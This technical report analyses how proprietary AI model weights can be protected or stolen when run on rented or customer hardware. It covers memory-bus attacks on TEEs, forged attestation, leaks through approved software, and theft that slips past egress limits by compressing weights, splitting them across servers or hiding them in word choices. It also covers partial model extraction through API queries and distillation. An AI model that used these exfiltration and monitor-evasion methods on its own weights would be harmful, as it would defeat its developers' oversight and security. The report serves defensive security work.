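To use the data key, the attacker also needs a copy of the 15 encrypted parts. The provider has one, and a technician with access to storage may too. An intruder who copied the parts last year could use a forged report today to get the key and decrypt the model. Owners often overlook this risk because the encrypted parts are harmless without the key.

The attack is harder for a stranger if the owner sets the KMS to accept requests only from a few known data centres, because the stranger then needs a connection from inside one of them. This is a small obstacle for the provider or its staff.

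With a KMS that accepts any genuine chip, the weights are only as safe as the least protected machine whose key still works. Guarding a thousand servers does not help if an attacker has physical access to an identical one elsewhere. Intel can revoke a stolen key once someone reports it, but the original server keeps working normally after the theft, and the thief has a strong incentive to keep it secret.

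### HyperTheft

According to Unmitigated Risk, a 2024 attack called HyperTheft extracts a model's weights, rather than its keys, through ciphertext side channels, which are leaks created by deterministic encryption. The weights stay the same while the model runs, but the program repeatedly writes changing intermediate results to the same addresses. Those results depend on the weights, so patterns in their ciphertext can reveal information about the results and the weights. A related attack, CipherSteal, uses such patterns to recover the model's inputs.

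A stolen attestation key is a greater threat to the 1-terabyte model than HyperTheft is. HyperTheft requires observing encrypted memory during computation, and the large model computes in GPU memory, which the host cannot observe. The attack is more relevant to a small model run entirely on a server's main processor. On recent AMD processors, ciphertext hiding should block an attacker who has only software access, but TEE.fail showed that it does not block one with a device on the memory bus.

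### Whether physical attacks can be out of scope

Chip makers have mostly declined to fix these physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation for TEE.fail because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position and lists three generations of affected DDR5 processors, including Xeon 6. For WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel also decided not to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. It pointed to a 2021 paper in which it had already stated the limits of its memory encryption.

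The exclusion also affects how to read the companies' security records. In *Breaking the Root of Trust*, Intel says that, apart from side channels, outside researchers have found no comparable breaks of confidential computing on its latest platforms. That is hard to reconcile with TEE.fail unless Intel is also excluding physical attacks.

AMD and Intel published these limits before the attacks appeared. Their memory encryption still protects the contents of a memory module that a technician removes.

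Their customers have been less careful in describing what TEEs protect against. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), a news article, quotes a post in which Anthropic says that a TEE "includes protections against physical attacks". This is true of the removed module, but many readers would take it to cover more. The article also quotes Meta as saying that TEEs protect against anyone with physical access to the hardware. Schneier objects that secure enclaves are supposed to withstand physical access.

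Excluding physical attacks from the threat model is reasonable if the model owner trusts a large cloud company to guard its buildings, since the chip stops administrators and the guards stop intruders. This reasoning fails when the host is the adversary, because the host employs the guards. An operator who wants to steal the weights can also keep the server for years, buy a second one to practise on, and describe any interruption as maintenance. If the attack equipment costs $1,000 and the weights cost $100 million to produce, the equipment costs one hundred-thousandth as much as the weights. Skilled people cost far more than the equipment, but the attack would still be worth the expense.

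In this setting, the owner must again rely on the operator's promise, at least for attacks that require opening the server. Intel implies this when it advises those who depend on a platform to understand its physical protection.

### Integrity checks and fresh encryption

Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors can attach a cryptographic check to each block of memory. Intel says this adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM, which have to redirect or alter data. Owners should require it where it is available. It does not fix the weakness that WireTap and TEE.fail exploit, because an observer can still see ciphertext repeat without changing any data.

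To stop the observer, the encryption must give a different result for every write. The processor has to store a counter for each block so it can decrypt the block later. If each 64-byte block needs an 8-byte counter and an 8-byte check, protecting 1 terabyte takes another 250 gigabytes of memory. An attacker could also replay old data along with its counter and check, so the processor has to keep a summary of all the counters inside the chip and update it as memory changes. These extra reads and writes slow down every program.

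No software update can add this to existing machines. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that the memory encryption engine could not be changed through microcode, the low-level instructions that a chip maker can update after sale. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for robust hardware fixes. Owners should assume that the servers they rent over the next few years will remain vulnerable to attacks on the memory bus.

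Memory makers could provide part of the protection. *SecDDR* (2022) proposes securing the connection between the processor and its memory against tampering and replay. One version puts security logic on the memory module, which then attests to the processor. The owner would have to trust the module and its manufacturer, because a malicious module could defeat the design. This may be acceptable to a large developer that can choose its suppliers, but the design is less helpful if a hostile operator buys the modules.

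Accelerator memory is sealed inside the chip's package, so there is no slot for an interposer. Attacks on ordinary memory modules would therefore expose much less data if the accelerator received the data key directly, but current Nvidia systems with Intel or AMD processors do not send it the key that way. TEE.fail predates Nvidia's Vera processors, so it gives no evidence about how well their memory would resist such attacks.

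### Tamper response

A server can use sensors to detect an opened case, a removed board or an unusual temperature, and then erase its keys. Dedicated devices for storing keys have long used such sensors. To protect weights, the server must also clear GPU memory, because the weights remain readable there after the data key is erased. Cutting the power is the simplest way to clear that memory, but it fails if an attacker can keep the power on or defeat the sensors.

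False alarms are expensive on a machine that serves customers, and technicians need to open servers to replace failed parts. The model's owner could require technicians to shut down the model before opening a server, and have the KMS block reloading until someone has inspected the machine. But an interposer planted before delivery would not trigger any sensor, so someone has to inspect new machines too.

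Tamper response on the owner's servers also does not protect against the use of a key stolen from a server elsewhere, so the KMS must be able to identify which machines are in the protected building.

### Binding attestation to an inspected site

The most practical remedy now is a list of approved chips. Every processor with SGX, TDX or SEV-SNP has an identifier that appears in its attestation evidence or certificates. Sakurai, of the confidential-computing company Acompany, proposes that the organisation in charge of a site sign a certificate for each of its chips. The KMS verifies the attestation report as usual, then checks that the chip in the report has a certificate from an organisation the owner trusts. In his tests on Intel machines, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds.

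Checking each chip against the owner's list stops an attacker with a server at home. The attacker can use a stolen key to sign a false measurement, but the chip maker's certificate ties that key to the chip it came from. If the key belongs to chip A and the owner's list contains only chips B and C, the KMS refuses the request. The organisation can also revoke its own certificate immediately if a machine leaves the site, without waiting for Intel or AMD.

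Chip makers have begun to offer similar tools. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements are signed statements that a machine belongs to a named owner. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) proposes a standard format for them. AMD can issue cloud companies a signing key that identifies the provider in each report. Sakurai notes that Intel's version covers only Intel processors and that AMD intends its keys for cloud providers, so a developer using both has to combine different systems.

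A certificate of ownership shows who is responsible for a chip, but not whether someone has put a device on its memory bus. Sakurai's design relies on the organisation to keep attackers away from its machines. An operator planning to steal weights would still certify its own machines, so the owner of the weights needs someone else to inspect them.

The owner's engineers could examine each server, record its chip identifier, seal the case and sign the certificate. Alternatively, several independent organisations could share the task. Sakurai describes one such group, the Proof of Cloud Alliance, which keeps a joint public registry linking chips to physical locations. Adding a machine requires a majority vote and evidence such as an in-person inspection. Sakurai criticises the cost and central coordination of this approach, but if the owner distrusts the site's operator, the added cost pays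 for independent verification, which self-certification cannot provide.

Inspection also has to continue after the first visit. If the operator moves an approved server to a laboratory, its chip identifier stays the same and the KMS will still accept it. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes to prove that a confidential virtual machine is running in a particular data centre by tying its attestation to a TPM, a separate security chip on the host. According to Sakurai, obtaining the TPM's evidence takes roughly 300 to 550 milliseconds, which hardly matters for a model that loads once every few weeks. A more serious drawback is that the owner then has to trust the TPM, and attackers have broken some TPMs through software alone.

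For the 1-terabyte model, a careful owner would accept keys only from listed chips, require memory-integrity checks, and have someone other than the operator inspect and monitor the room. If the operator refuses outside inspection, the owner has little way to tell whether someone is opening the machine, and should assume that someone might be when deciding whether to send the weights.

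## Weight leakage through approved software and outputs

Weights can leak through software that the model owner approved, even if an inspector in the server room stops anyone from attaching a probe. The loader has permission to read the weights and to send text out of the TEE, so a flaw in it can let an attacker send out the weights. The machine still passes attestation because it is running the program the owner expected. A competitor can also gain some of a model's value from its answers, without copying the weights.

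### Flaws in the approved program

Suppose an attacker sends a 10-byte request labeled as 1,000 bytes long. A badly written program may copy 1,000 bytes into its reply, taking the other 990 from whatever is next in memory. By repeating the request, the attacker can read protected memory piece by piece. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that errors in handling input can also let an attacker run their own code inside the TEE.

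A hostile provider has more opportunities than an ordinary user to exploit such errors. Because the provider relays the loader's messages, it can impersonate the KMS, storage or DNS (the internet's address directory) and send malformed replies. Encrypted connections prevent impersonation only if the loader checks certificates correctly, and ordinary DNS is unencrypted.

The owner also relies on code that other people wrote, including the operating system and machine-learning libraries. In December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package under the name of a component used by the machine-learning library PyTorch. People who installed PyTorch's test version during a period of about five days also got the malicious package, which used DNS requests to send out files from their computers. Reproducible builds do not prevent this, because both builders would include the same malicious package.

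Deploying a downloaded model can also expose weights to theft. *ModeLeak*, a report by Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an attack on Google's Vertex AI service. A customer deploys a poisoned model from a public repository, which lets the attacker steal the customer's other models and adapters, the small sets of extra weights that specialise a model for a task.

Logging can expose weights even when no attacker is inside the TEE. When a program crashes, the operating system may save its memory to disk so engineers can find the fault. If that disk belongs to the provider and the software does not encrypt the file, the provider gets whatever weights or keys were in memory.

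The owner should keep the loader small, disable crash dumps, restrict logs to a short list of fields, and limit which network addresses the loader can contact. Putting the code that reads requests in a separate process without access to the weights also reduces what a bug in that code can expose.

### Permitted operations that leak in combination

Reviewers can approve every accelerator operation and still miss a way to combine them. A language model repeatedly multiplies a table of weights, W, by a list of inputs, x:

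y = Wx

Suppose the rows of a weight matrix W are (3, 5) and (2, 7). A hostile host that can choose the input (1, 0) and read the result gets (3, 2), the first column of W. The input (0, 1) gives it the second column. If the matrix has 10,000 columns, 10,000 such inputs reveal every weight. Multiplying by W and sending results to the host are both essential to the model. The weights leak because the host can choose the raw input to the multiplication and see the raw result.

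Checking every combination by hand is impractical because 20 approved operations allow 20⁵, or 3.2 million, sequences of five. The remedies described earlier, fixing the sequence or merging operations into larger verified ones, suit ordinary inference because it repeats the same steps. They are harder to apply to research that needs to inspect a model's internal values. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether these remedies will work for training, fine-tuning and interpretability research.

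### Egress limits

An egress limit caps how much data can leave, whichever flaw the attacker uses. The minimum time for a theft is

time = weight size ÷ permitted rate

The table applies this formula to the 1-terabyte model, two compressed versions and two smaller secrets.

| What the thief takes | Size | At 10 megabytes a second | At 100 kilobytes a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, 8 bits per weight | 1 terabyte | 28 hours | 116 days |
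| Model compressed to 3 bits per weight | 375 gigabytes | 10 hours | 43 days |
| Model compressed to 1.5 bits per weight | 188 gigabytes | 5 hours | 22 days |
| An adapter | 1 gigabyte | 100 seconds | 3 hours |
| The data key | 32 bytes | Under a millisecond | Under a millisecond |

An egress limit does not protect the data key, because a provider that already holds the encrypted weights needs only the key's 32 bytes to decrypt them. The loader should erase the key as soon as it has decrypted the model, and the owner should not count on 116 days if a bug could expose the key first. Egress limits also do little for a bank whose only secret is an adapter for a public model.

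Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company had introduced preliminary and experimental egress limits, and expected to lower them over time until stealing weights before anyone noticed became very difficult. The work had already helped the company's staff understand what data was leaving their systems.

### How far a thief can compress the weights

A thief can accept more compression than a company serving customers, because the thief can repair the model later. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) replaced groups of weights with entries from a shared table, then retrained the damaged model. They claim compression of 16 to 100 times with little loss.

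Their tests support only part of this claim. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test where guessing would score 25%, a model with 1.5 billion parameters fell from 56.5% to 54.9% when compressed to 1.15 bits per weight, about 14 times smaller than the original 16-bit version. A seven-billion-parameter model, which they retrained on much less data, fell from 70.5% to 65.5% at 3 bits and to 48.5% at 1.5 bits. For the most extreme figure, 160 times for a 70-billion-parameter model, they measured how closely the compressed weights matched the originals but did not test whether the model still worked.

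The 1-terabyte model already uses 8 bits per weight, so compressing it to 1.5 bits makes it about five times smaller. Brown and colleagues found signs that larger models compress better, but did not test any model near a trillion parameters. An owner should probably plan for a theft that takes 22 days rather than 116.

Slowing a theft of the weights helps only if someone is likely to detect it. If the chance of detection is 0.1% a day, a thief has an 89% chance of finishing a 116-day theft unnoticed. At 5% a day, the thief's chance falls to 0.3%, but compressing the weights so that the theft takes 22 days raises it to 32%.

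Part of a model is usually worth much less than the whole, because each layer depends on the others. If a thief steals the weights slowly, the owner can try to make parts stolen at different times incompatible by regularly changing the weights in ways that don't affect the model's answers. For example, doubling one set of weights and halving the next can leave their product the same. Brown and colleagues found that a thief could undo a more complex version of this for a single layer with little effort, though recovering a whole model seemed much harder.

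They also hid a 128-bit mark in one layer to identify where and when a copy was stolen. The mark survived further training, but they did not test it against deliberate attempts to remove it. The mark would help an owner trace a theft but would not prevent one.

### The bandwidth that users need

An owner can set a low limit on outgoing data only if users need little data. If a machine produces 4,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes of text per token, it sends 16 kilobytes a second, well under a limit of 100 kilobytes a second. A service with 1,000 such machines sends 16 megabytes a second, enough to transfer 1 terabyte in about 17 hours.

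*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Greenblatt, 2024) proposes compressing the model's answers before they leave. A small language model on each side of the limit predicts the next word, so the sender transmits only the information needed to correct the prediction. Greenblatt gave the approach about a 25% chance of cheaply ruling out theft over the network. He later thought smaller models had weakened the case for it, although reasoning that users never see does not have to be sent out. Larger models such as Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, strengthen the case again.

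Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, compressed chat text to less than 2 bits per token, roughly a tenth of the size of the uncompressed tokens. At 2 bits per token, the 1,000 machines would need only 1 megabyte a second, and copying the full terabyte at that rate would take about 12 days.

They also tested a much tighter limit, in which a large model sends only yes-or-no answers to a smaller model's questions. The small model retried school mathematics problems that it had failed but the large model could solve. It corrected 23% of them with ten answers from the large model and 19% when it answered its own questions, so little of the improvement came from the large model. The method is too weak to replace ordinary access.

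Images and video need far more bandwidth than text. Brown and colleagues consider an attacker with 200,000 fake accounts who hides stolen data in a tenth of the output. By their usage estimates, stealing an uncompressed 1-terabyte model would take about four and a half years through text alone. It would take 33 days if each user also received one image a day, and about an hour if they also received half an hour of audio and half an hour of video. Owners can reduce this risk by generating media on separate machines that do not hold the language model's weights.

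### Parallel theft and hidden data

The limit has to apply to the combined output of all copies of the model. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which 10,000 servers each leak a different ten-thousandth of the weights. For the 1-terabyte model, each share is 100 megabytes. If each server has its own limit of 100 kilobytes a second, the attacker can steal all the weights in less than 17 minutes. Sites run by different providers also need to share one limit, or an attacker can take part of the weights from each.

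Limits on individual file size are easy to evade. MITRE ATT&CK's *Data Transfer Size Limits*, part of a public catalogue of hacking techniques, records that the group LuminousMoth split archives to get around a 5-megabyte limit. The owner therefore has to count total bytes over time.

An attacker who stays under the limit can hide weights in normal answers. If "but" and "however" both fit a sentence, choosing between them can encode one bit. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues propose recording the random number that determines each word choice and repeating the calculation on a separate trusted machine to check the answer. Small differences between chips also cause some mismatches, so an attacker can still hide a little data among them. On a 30-billion-parameter model, they estimate that less than 0.5% of the traffic could still carry stolen data. At 1 terabyte of traffic a day, stealing a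 1-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of one. The checking machine also needs the weights, so the owner has to protect another copy.

A provider can remove an egress limit that it enforces itself, and it receives everything the TEE sends before the data reaches the outside network. Such a limit works against an intruder at an honest provider, but the owner needs a tamper-resistant device between the TEE and the provider's systems to guard against the provider itself. Thiergart and colleagues call for hardware to enforce the limit but do not specify a figure for it. They also say that owners need other controls if the model is not much larger than the output it has to send.

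### Recovering part of a model through queries

An attacker with only customer access can sometimes calculate weights from a model's answers, as *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) demonstrated. A language model's last layer turns an internal list of numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary. If the list has 2,048 numbers and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the 50,000 scores can vary in at most 2,048 independent ways. An attacker who collects more than 2,048 sets of scores can count these ways to find the length of the list. From the same data, the attacker can also calculate the last layer's weights, up to a change of coordinates that leaves the model's scores the same.

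OpenAI showed probabilities for only a few likely tokens, but let customers raise the score of any token. By raising different tokens in turn, Carlini and colleagues reconstructed the scores that OpenAI did not show. For less than $20, they recovered the last layers of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, whose internal lists had 1,024 and 2,048 numbers. They also found the length of GPT-3.5 Turbo's list and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost under $2,000.

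OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response to the attack. OpenAI stopped customers from using score adjustments to reveal extra probabilities. The attack never recovered a whole model, and the last layer is a small share of a large one. In a trillion-parameter model with an internal list of 10,000 numbers and a vocabulary of 100,000, that layer holds 1 billion weights, or 0.1%. The result is still a good reason to return only as much numerical detail as customers need.

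### Training another model on the answers

Distillation transfers a model's abilities rather than its weights. A competitor sends the model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Brown and colleagues, citing research from 2023 and 2024, say that the resulting models typically perform much worse than the original. A competitor that already has a strong model may need only examples of particular skills, such as programming.

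In January 2025 OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence of distillation by the Chinese company DeepSeek, but it did not publish it. Anthropic gave much more detail in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic competes with all three companies, and outsiders cannot easily check its attribution because Anthropic holds the account records.

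Those figures work out to fewer than 700 exchanges per account on average, which a busy legitimate customer could easily exceed. A limit on each account would miss much of the activity, so the company has to look instead for accounts that share payment details, network addresses or unusually similar prompts. An egress limit would not help much either. If each answer averaged 1,000 tokens, 16 million answers would contain about 64 gigabytes of text, all of it output the service was meant to send.

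### Matching the control to the loss

| Loss | Most useful controls |
|---|---|
| Weights or keys leaked by bugs, dependencies or logs | Software review, fewer dependencies, restricted logs |
| Weights leaked by combining permitted operations | Review of the whole workload, fixed sequences of operations |
| Weights hidden in ordinary answers | A total egress limit, checks on the model's output |
| Part of the model calculated from answers | Less detailed output, query monitoring |
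| Abilities copied through distillation | Identity checks, links between related accounts, query monitoring |

Query monitoring conflicts with the privacy that confidential computing can offer data owners. If a hospital encrypts its prompts so that only the TEE can read them, the model owner cannot inspect them for signs of distillation. The owner could run the monitor inside the TEE and have it report only a warning or a count, but the hospital would have to review that code as well. At a customer's own site, the owner may prefer a cap on total queries, which the loader can enforce without revealing what anyone asked.

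## What hardware replaces in clouds, customer sites and foreign data centres

A bug in the loader endangers the weights at any site, but sites differ in whether the operator can also open the server and whether a government can order the operator to open it.

### A rented machine in a large cloud

Google Cloud's Confidential Space is a working example of key release on rented hardware. Several organisations can put secrets into one TEE, and the company operating the program there cannot see them. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced that the service was generally available on Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, such as the H100. Customers can have Intel, rather than Google, check the attestation report before a KMS releases a key.

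A model owner who releases keys this way no longer has to trust Google's assurance that its administrators cannot read the weights or substitute another loader. The owner still relies on Google to guard the building, keep the service running and, if Google's own KMS holds the wrapping key, leave the release policy unchanged.

Google is also working with Apple to run Private Cloud Compute, Apple's service for processing users' AI requests, on Google's machines. The system combines Intel's TDX, Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, Google's Titan security chip and open-source host software. Lugani and Narjala present the system as protection for Apple's users. It would also hide Apple's weights in memory from Google's administrators, but whether Google could copy the stored weights depends on how Apple encrypts and delivers them.

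### Who has confirmed TEE protection for production weights

As of October 2026, no leading developer appears to have publicly confirmed that TEEs protect its production weights in the commercial clouds it rents. The public statements describe research, plans, protection of user data, or machines at customers' sites.

Anthropic said in 2025 that it was working on its own implementation of confidential inference. The design relies on the provider's hypervisor to isolate the loader, so even a finished version would protect the weights less than a TEE that keeps the provider out.

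A year later, Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy security chief, gave a keynote at an industry conference on confidential computing. In the abstract, he predicts that AI models will stop developers from shipping security bugs within two to five years, and argues that a leak of such a model's weights would give attackers the advantage. He calls confidential computing "the control that protects the control". This is a strong endorsement from someone who would know what Anthropic uses, but he does not say that Claude runs on confidential computing.

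*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* reports that Apple, Google and Meta already run confidential systems in production, mainly to keep users' data private. It speculates that OpenAI and Anthropic are probably building them too.

The Canadian developer Cohere sells an encrypted version of its hosted service, still in beta, that also protects users rather than weights. Cohere's *Security Model* states that the goal is to keep prompts and responses from everyone outside the TEE, including Cohere. Cohere's *Encryption & Key Management* lists keys for encrypting memory and users' requests, and explains how one attested machine shares request keys with another. It lists no key that encrypts the model or that a KMS releases to a loader. The protected memory presumably also protects the weights while the model runs, but the documentation does not indicate that stored copies get similar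 protection. According to Cohere's *Supported Models*, the service runs on infrastructure that Cohere manages, so customers do not receive the weights.

The most direct claim about a leading developer's weights comes from the chip maker Nvidia. Its *Confidential AI Solutions* says that Dell and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, use Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode to protect proprietary weights on customers' own premises. It makes a similar claim about Deepgram, a smaller company that sells speech models. These are a vendor's customer stories, and they concern customer sites rather than clouds.

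It makes sense that customer sites came first. A developer that already trusts Amazon or Google can run its model there without a TEE, but few developers would leave readable weights in a customer's server room.

Cloud companies are now selling stronger protections. Corvex (2026), a small AI cloud, says it has confidential computing in production on servers with several B200s, including encrypted links between GPUs, but names no leading developer as a user. In October 2026, its larger competitor CoreWeave announced a security framework, and one of its executives said that security "cannot rest on a provider's promises about its own behavior". Parts of the framework still rest on such promises. CoreWeave states that it does not train its own models on customers' weights, and while customers can hold the keys to their stored data, the company only "intends" to protect data in use, starting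 with some of its dedicated machines.

On 21 October 2026, Nvidia launched Confidential Bare Metal, which removes the provider's hypervisor, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). Nvidia aims it at leading developers that run models on other companies' machines. The launch makes confirmed production use more likely over the next year, but it is not evidence of production use so far.

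A developer that confirmed TEE protection in one cloud might still have exposed copies of its weights elsewhere. elsiejang1 notes that Anthropic, for example, now partners with all three of the largest cloud companies.

### Nvidia's design for customer sites

In June 2026, Nvidia updated its reference architecture (a detailed blueprint) for running proprietary models on customers' own machines. Nvidia's *Introduction* compares the design with the two usual choices. Customers who use a developer's hosted service have to send their data off site, though the developer keeps its weights. Customers can keep their data on site by downloading an open model, but its weights are public. Nvidia says confidential computing protects the customer's data and lets the developer keep "exclusive control" of the weights.

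To deploy the 1-terabyte model this way, the owner prepares a virtual-machine image with remote login disabled and delivers it with the encrypted weights. The customer supplies the server, starts the virtual machine and decides who may send prompts and which records to keep. Fortanix's software checks the processor and GPUs, then releases the key under a policy the owner controls. The prompts and answers stay inside the customer's environment, and the owner does not see them.

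"Exclusive control" overstates the protection. Nvidia's threat model covers an administrator who tries to read the virtual machine's memory, a thief who takes the disk, and anyone who attaches ordinary debugging tools. It excludes physical attacks, side channels, flaws in the inference software and a compromised key-release administrator. Nvidia's more careful claim is that the operator should not see weights "through normal platform control", which does not cover a customer that opens its own server.

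Nvidia's version for Kubernetes, a system that distributes programs across a group of machines, has the same exclusions. In both versions, the customer can stop the model at any time, and neither protects the customer from a malicious image supplied by the developer.

In its blueprint, Nvidia lists AMD's EPYC Milan among the supported processors, despite the attack by Shen and Qin. The test configuration that Nvidia describes in detail uses a newer AMD processor with eight RTX Pro 6000 GPUs. Together, the GPUs have about 816 gigabytes of memory, which is too little for the 1-terabyte model. An owner could use B200s instead, which Nvidia also supports.

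The RTX Pro 6000 has another disadvantage at a customer's site. Its memory chips are on the circuit board around the GPU, while the H100's are inside a sealed package with the GPU. Before sending valuable weights to an RTX Pro 6000, an owner should ask Nvidia how it protects the connections on the board.

### Gemini outside Google's buildings

Google's on-premises version of Gemini is the clearest case of a leading developer putting its model on machines in other organisations' buildings. In *NVIDIA Brings Agentic AI Reasoning to Enterprises With Google Cloud*, Hecht announced that Gemini would run on Google Distributed Cloud, Google's system for customer sites, using Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode. The arrangement is meant to protect users' prompts and to protect the model from unauthorised access or tampering. Google Cloud names DGX B200 and HGX B200 servers, available from Dell, as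 the hardware.

Cirrascale, a smaller cloud company, also offers Gemini at customers' sites. TechIntelPro's *Cirrascale Brings Gemini On Premises via Google Distributed Cloud* presents this offering as part of Google's system. *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* contrasts the offering with Google's system and quotes Cirrascale's Driggers, who says that Cirrascale or the customer owns the hardware and that it is "completely outside of Google". If he is right, Google owns neither the building nor the machine, and a contract alone would give it little protection.

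According to the same article's title, Gemini vanishes when someone pulls the plug. This fairly describes the readable copy, because GPU memory loses its contents without power. The encrypted file remains on the disk, so the model is safe only if the key is stored somewhere else.

The loader on an air-gapped server, which has no connection to outside networks, cannot contact a KMS in the owner's office. Either the site has its own KMS, which puts the wrapping key in the customer's building, or someone brings the key each time the model starts. A local KMS should at least be a separate tamper-resistant device that erases its keys if someone opens it.

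The owner also cannot quickly tell an air-gapped site that a chip's key has been stolen. Nvidia advises such sites to store the reference values for GPU attestation in advance, and they need stored revocation lists too. If a technician delivers a new list every 90 days and Intel revokes a stolen key the day after a visit, the local KMS could accept that key for another 89 days. Query monitoring has the same delay, so a customer could collect millions of answers to train its own model before the owner saw any record of them. A fixed query cap is therefore more useful here than at a connected site.

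Confidential computing hardware still helps the owner at these sites, because someone would have to plan a physical attack to steal the weights. Without the hardware, any of the customer's administrators could copy them in an afternoon, perhaps without the customer's management knowing. The owner can reduce the risk of a physical attack with seals and inspections, but needs the customer's consent for both.

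### A large project in Australia

In September 2026, Nvidia (2026) announced that it was working with Australian companies to build up to 2 gigawatts of AI data centres by 2027. Nvidia will supply the computing platform, and Firmus, Sharon AI, IREN and other local providers will operate the sites. Firmus also wants to serve customers elsewhere in Asia and the Pacific. The announcement does not describe how the sites would protect a foreign developer's weights, so the following case, in which an American developer rents space there, is hypothetical.

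The developer would probably depend on more than one local company, because the owner of a data-centre building often doesn't run the servers inside. Both companies employ people who need to enter the building. If a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 processors uses about 200 kilowatts including cooling, 2 gigawatts could power 10,000 racks. A developer that rents 50 of these racks has to inspect and list 1,800 processors. If technicians replace 5% of the processors each year, an inspector must check another 90 annually.

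The developer can send its own engineers to watch the racks. This helps more against a dishonest technician than against the Australian government, because engineers who live in Australia have to obey its laws.

Hardware protects the weights well if police switch off the servers and take them away, because only the encrypted file is left. But a state that seizes encrypted weights can keep them for years in case someone leaks the key, so the owner should destroy the data key once no approved machine needs it.

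Police who take over the building and leave the power on are a bigger threat. The weights stay in GPU memory, and specialists can examine the servers in place for as long as they need, so it doesn't matter that a liquid-cooled rack using 200 kilowatts is hard to move while running. The police can also defeat a lease by pausing the virtual machine.

### When a state gives orders to the operator

Australia's Assistance and Access Act 2018 shows what such an order might look like. It lets agencies require many kinds of technology company to help with serious criminal investigations and national security, including by removing encryption the company itself applied, if it can. The Act forbids orders that would create a "systemic weakness", meaning one that affects a whole class of technology, and makes it a crime to disclose an order without authorisation. Nobody appears to have publicly tested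 the Act against a company hosting AI weights.

Australia is a close ally of the United States, and its agencies have little obvious reason to take an American company's model. A similar order from a less friendly government would be more worrying.

A contract offers the least protection when a government demands access to the weights. It usually allows the operator to obey the law, and a duty to warn the owner has no effect if the law requires secrecy. Hardware can do better because it limits what the operator can hand over. An operator ordered to copy the weights can provide them only in encrypted form. But the operator can still obey an order to let government technicians attach a device to the memory bus.

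American cloud companies with data centres abroad are also subject to the CLOUD Act of 2018, which requires them to produce data under their control in response to valid US legal demands, wherever they store it. If the model owner holds the key, the cloud company has no readable weights to produce.

Cohere makes a similar argument about user data. *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* says that Cohere could not hand over prompts and responses because the keys never leave the TEE and Cohere can turn off retention. This reasoning does not extend to Cohere's weights, because a court with authority over Cohere could order it to hand over its own copy. A TEE in someone else's data centre would not prevent that.

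### When a state gives orders to the chip maker

Intel, AMD and Nvidia sign the firmware for their chips, and a government that cannot enter the building may still have power over one of these companies. If it forced the company to sign a version that reveals protected memory, the operator could install it. SEV-SNP attestation identifies AMD's security firmware by version number rather than by a hash, so a malicious version could report the usual number and the owner's KMS would accept it.

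Chip makers could also help someone forge attestation reports. Nvidia puts a private signing key into each GPU during manufacture and issues the certificate that shows the key is genuine. If ordered to, a chip maker could certify a key held by an intelligence agency. The agency could then forge reports, as TEE.fail did with a stolen Intel key, but without opening a server. A list of approved chips would not help if the false certificate named a chip on the list. The owner could record each chip's public key during inspection and reject any other, but this fails if the chip maker has kept a copy of the private key.

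Ordering the company that checks attestation to send a false "pass" would be simpler still, and it would work if the owner's KMS accepts any "pass" from Intel's or a cloud company's online service. Owners of very valuable weights should check the signatures and measurements themselves.

No maker of TEE hardware is publicly known to have received an order of this kind. The closest precedent is from February 2016, when a US judge ordered Apple to write software that would let the FBI guess the passcode of a dead attacker's iPhone. The phone would run the software only if Apple signed it. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case in March after getting into the phone another way. Meanwhile, a judge in New York had refused to make Apple unlock a different phone. American courts therefore never settled whether a company must sign software that defeats its own security.

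Nvidia already works closely with its home government on other matters. The company says it has expanded its export-control programmes to oversee how customers deploy and access its technology. Signing malicious firmware would be a far more serious step, and would ruin Nvidia's reputation if anyone found out. Still, owners of model weights should not assume that the chip maker is beyond the reach of governments.

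How much this matters depends on which government the owner fears. An American developer with servers in a hostile country benefits from American chips, because the local government has little power over Intel or Nvidia. A Canadian or French developer that fears the US government can put the servers in its own country, with a local operator and a contract under local law, but it can still depend on American companies for every attestation report.

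### What each form of protection covers

The table assumes that the owner controls the KMS and that the hardware and approved software work as intended.

| Threat | What a contract does | What hardware does | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading memory | Forbids it and allows a claim for damages | Blocks administrators who use host software | Chip flaws, side channels and physical attacks |
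| Copying stored weights | Limits copying and requires deletion | Ties the key to an approved machine, so the copy is unreadable | Theft of the key, even years later |
| Swapping software | Requires the agreed version | Changes the measurement, so the KMS refuses the key | Bugs in approved software, malicious signed firmware |
| Probing hardware | Requires guards and limits who may open servers | Makes some probes harder, especially inside sealed GPU packages | Trust in whoever controls the building |
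| Refusing service | Sets refunds or penalties | Nothing | The operator's cooperation, or a second site |
| Seizing machines | Requires a warning if the law allows one | Leaves only encrypted weights on machines without power | Attacks on machines that stay on |
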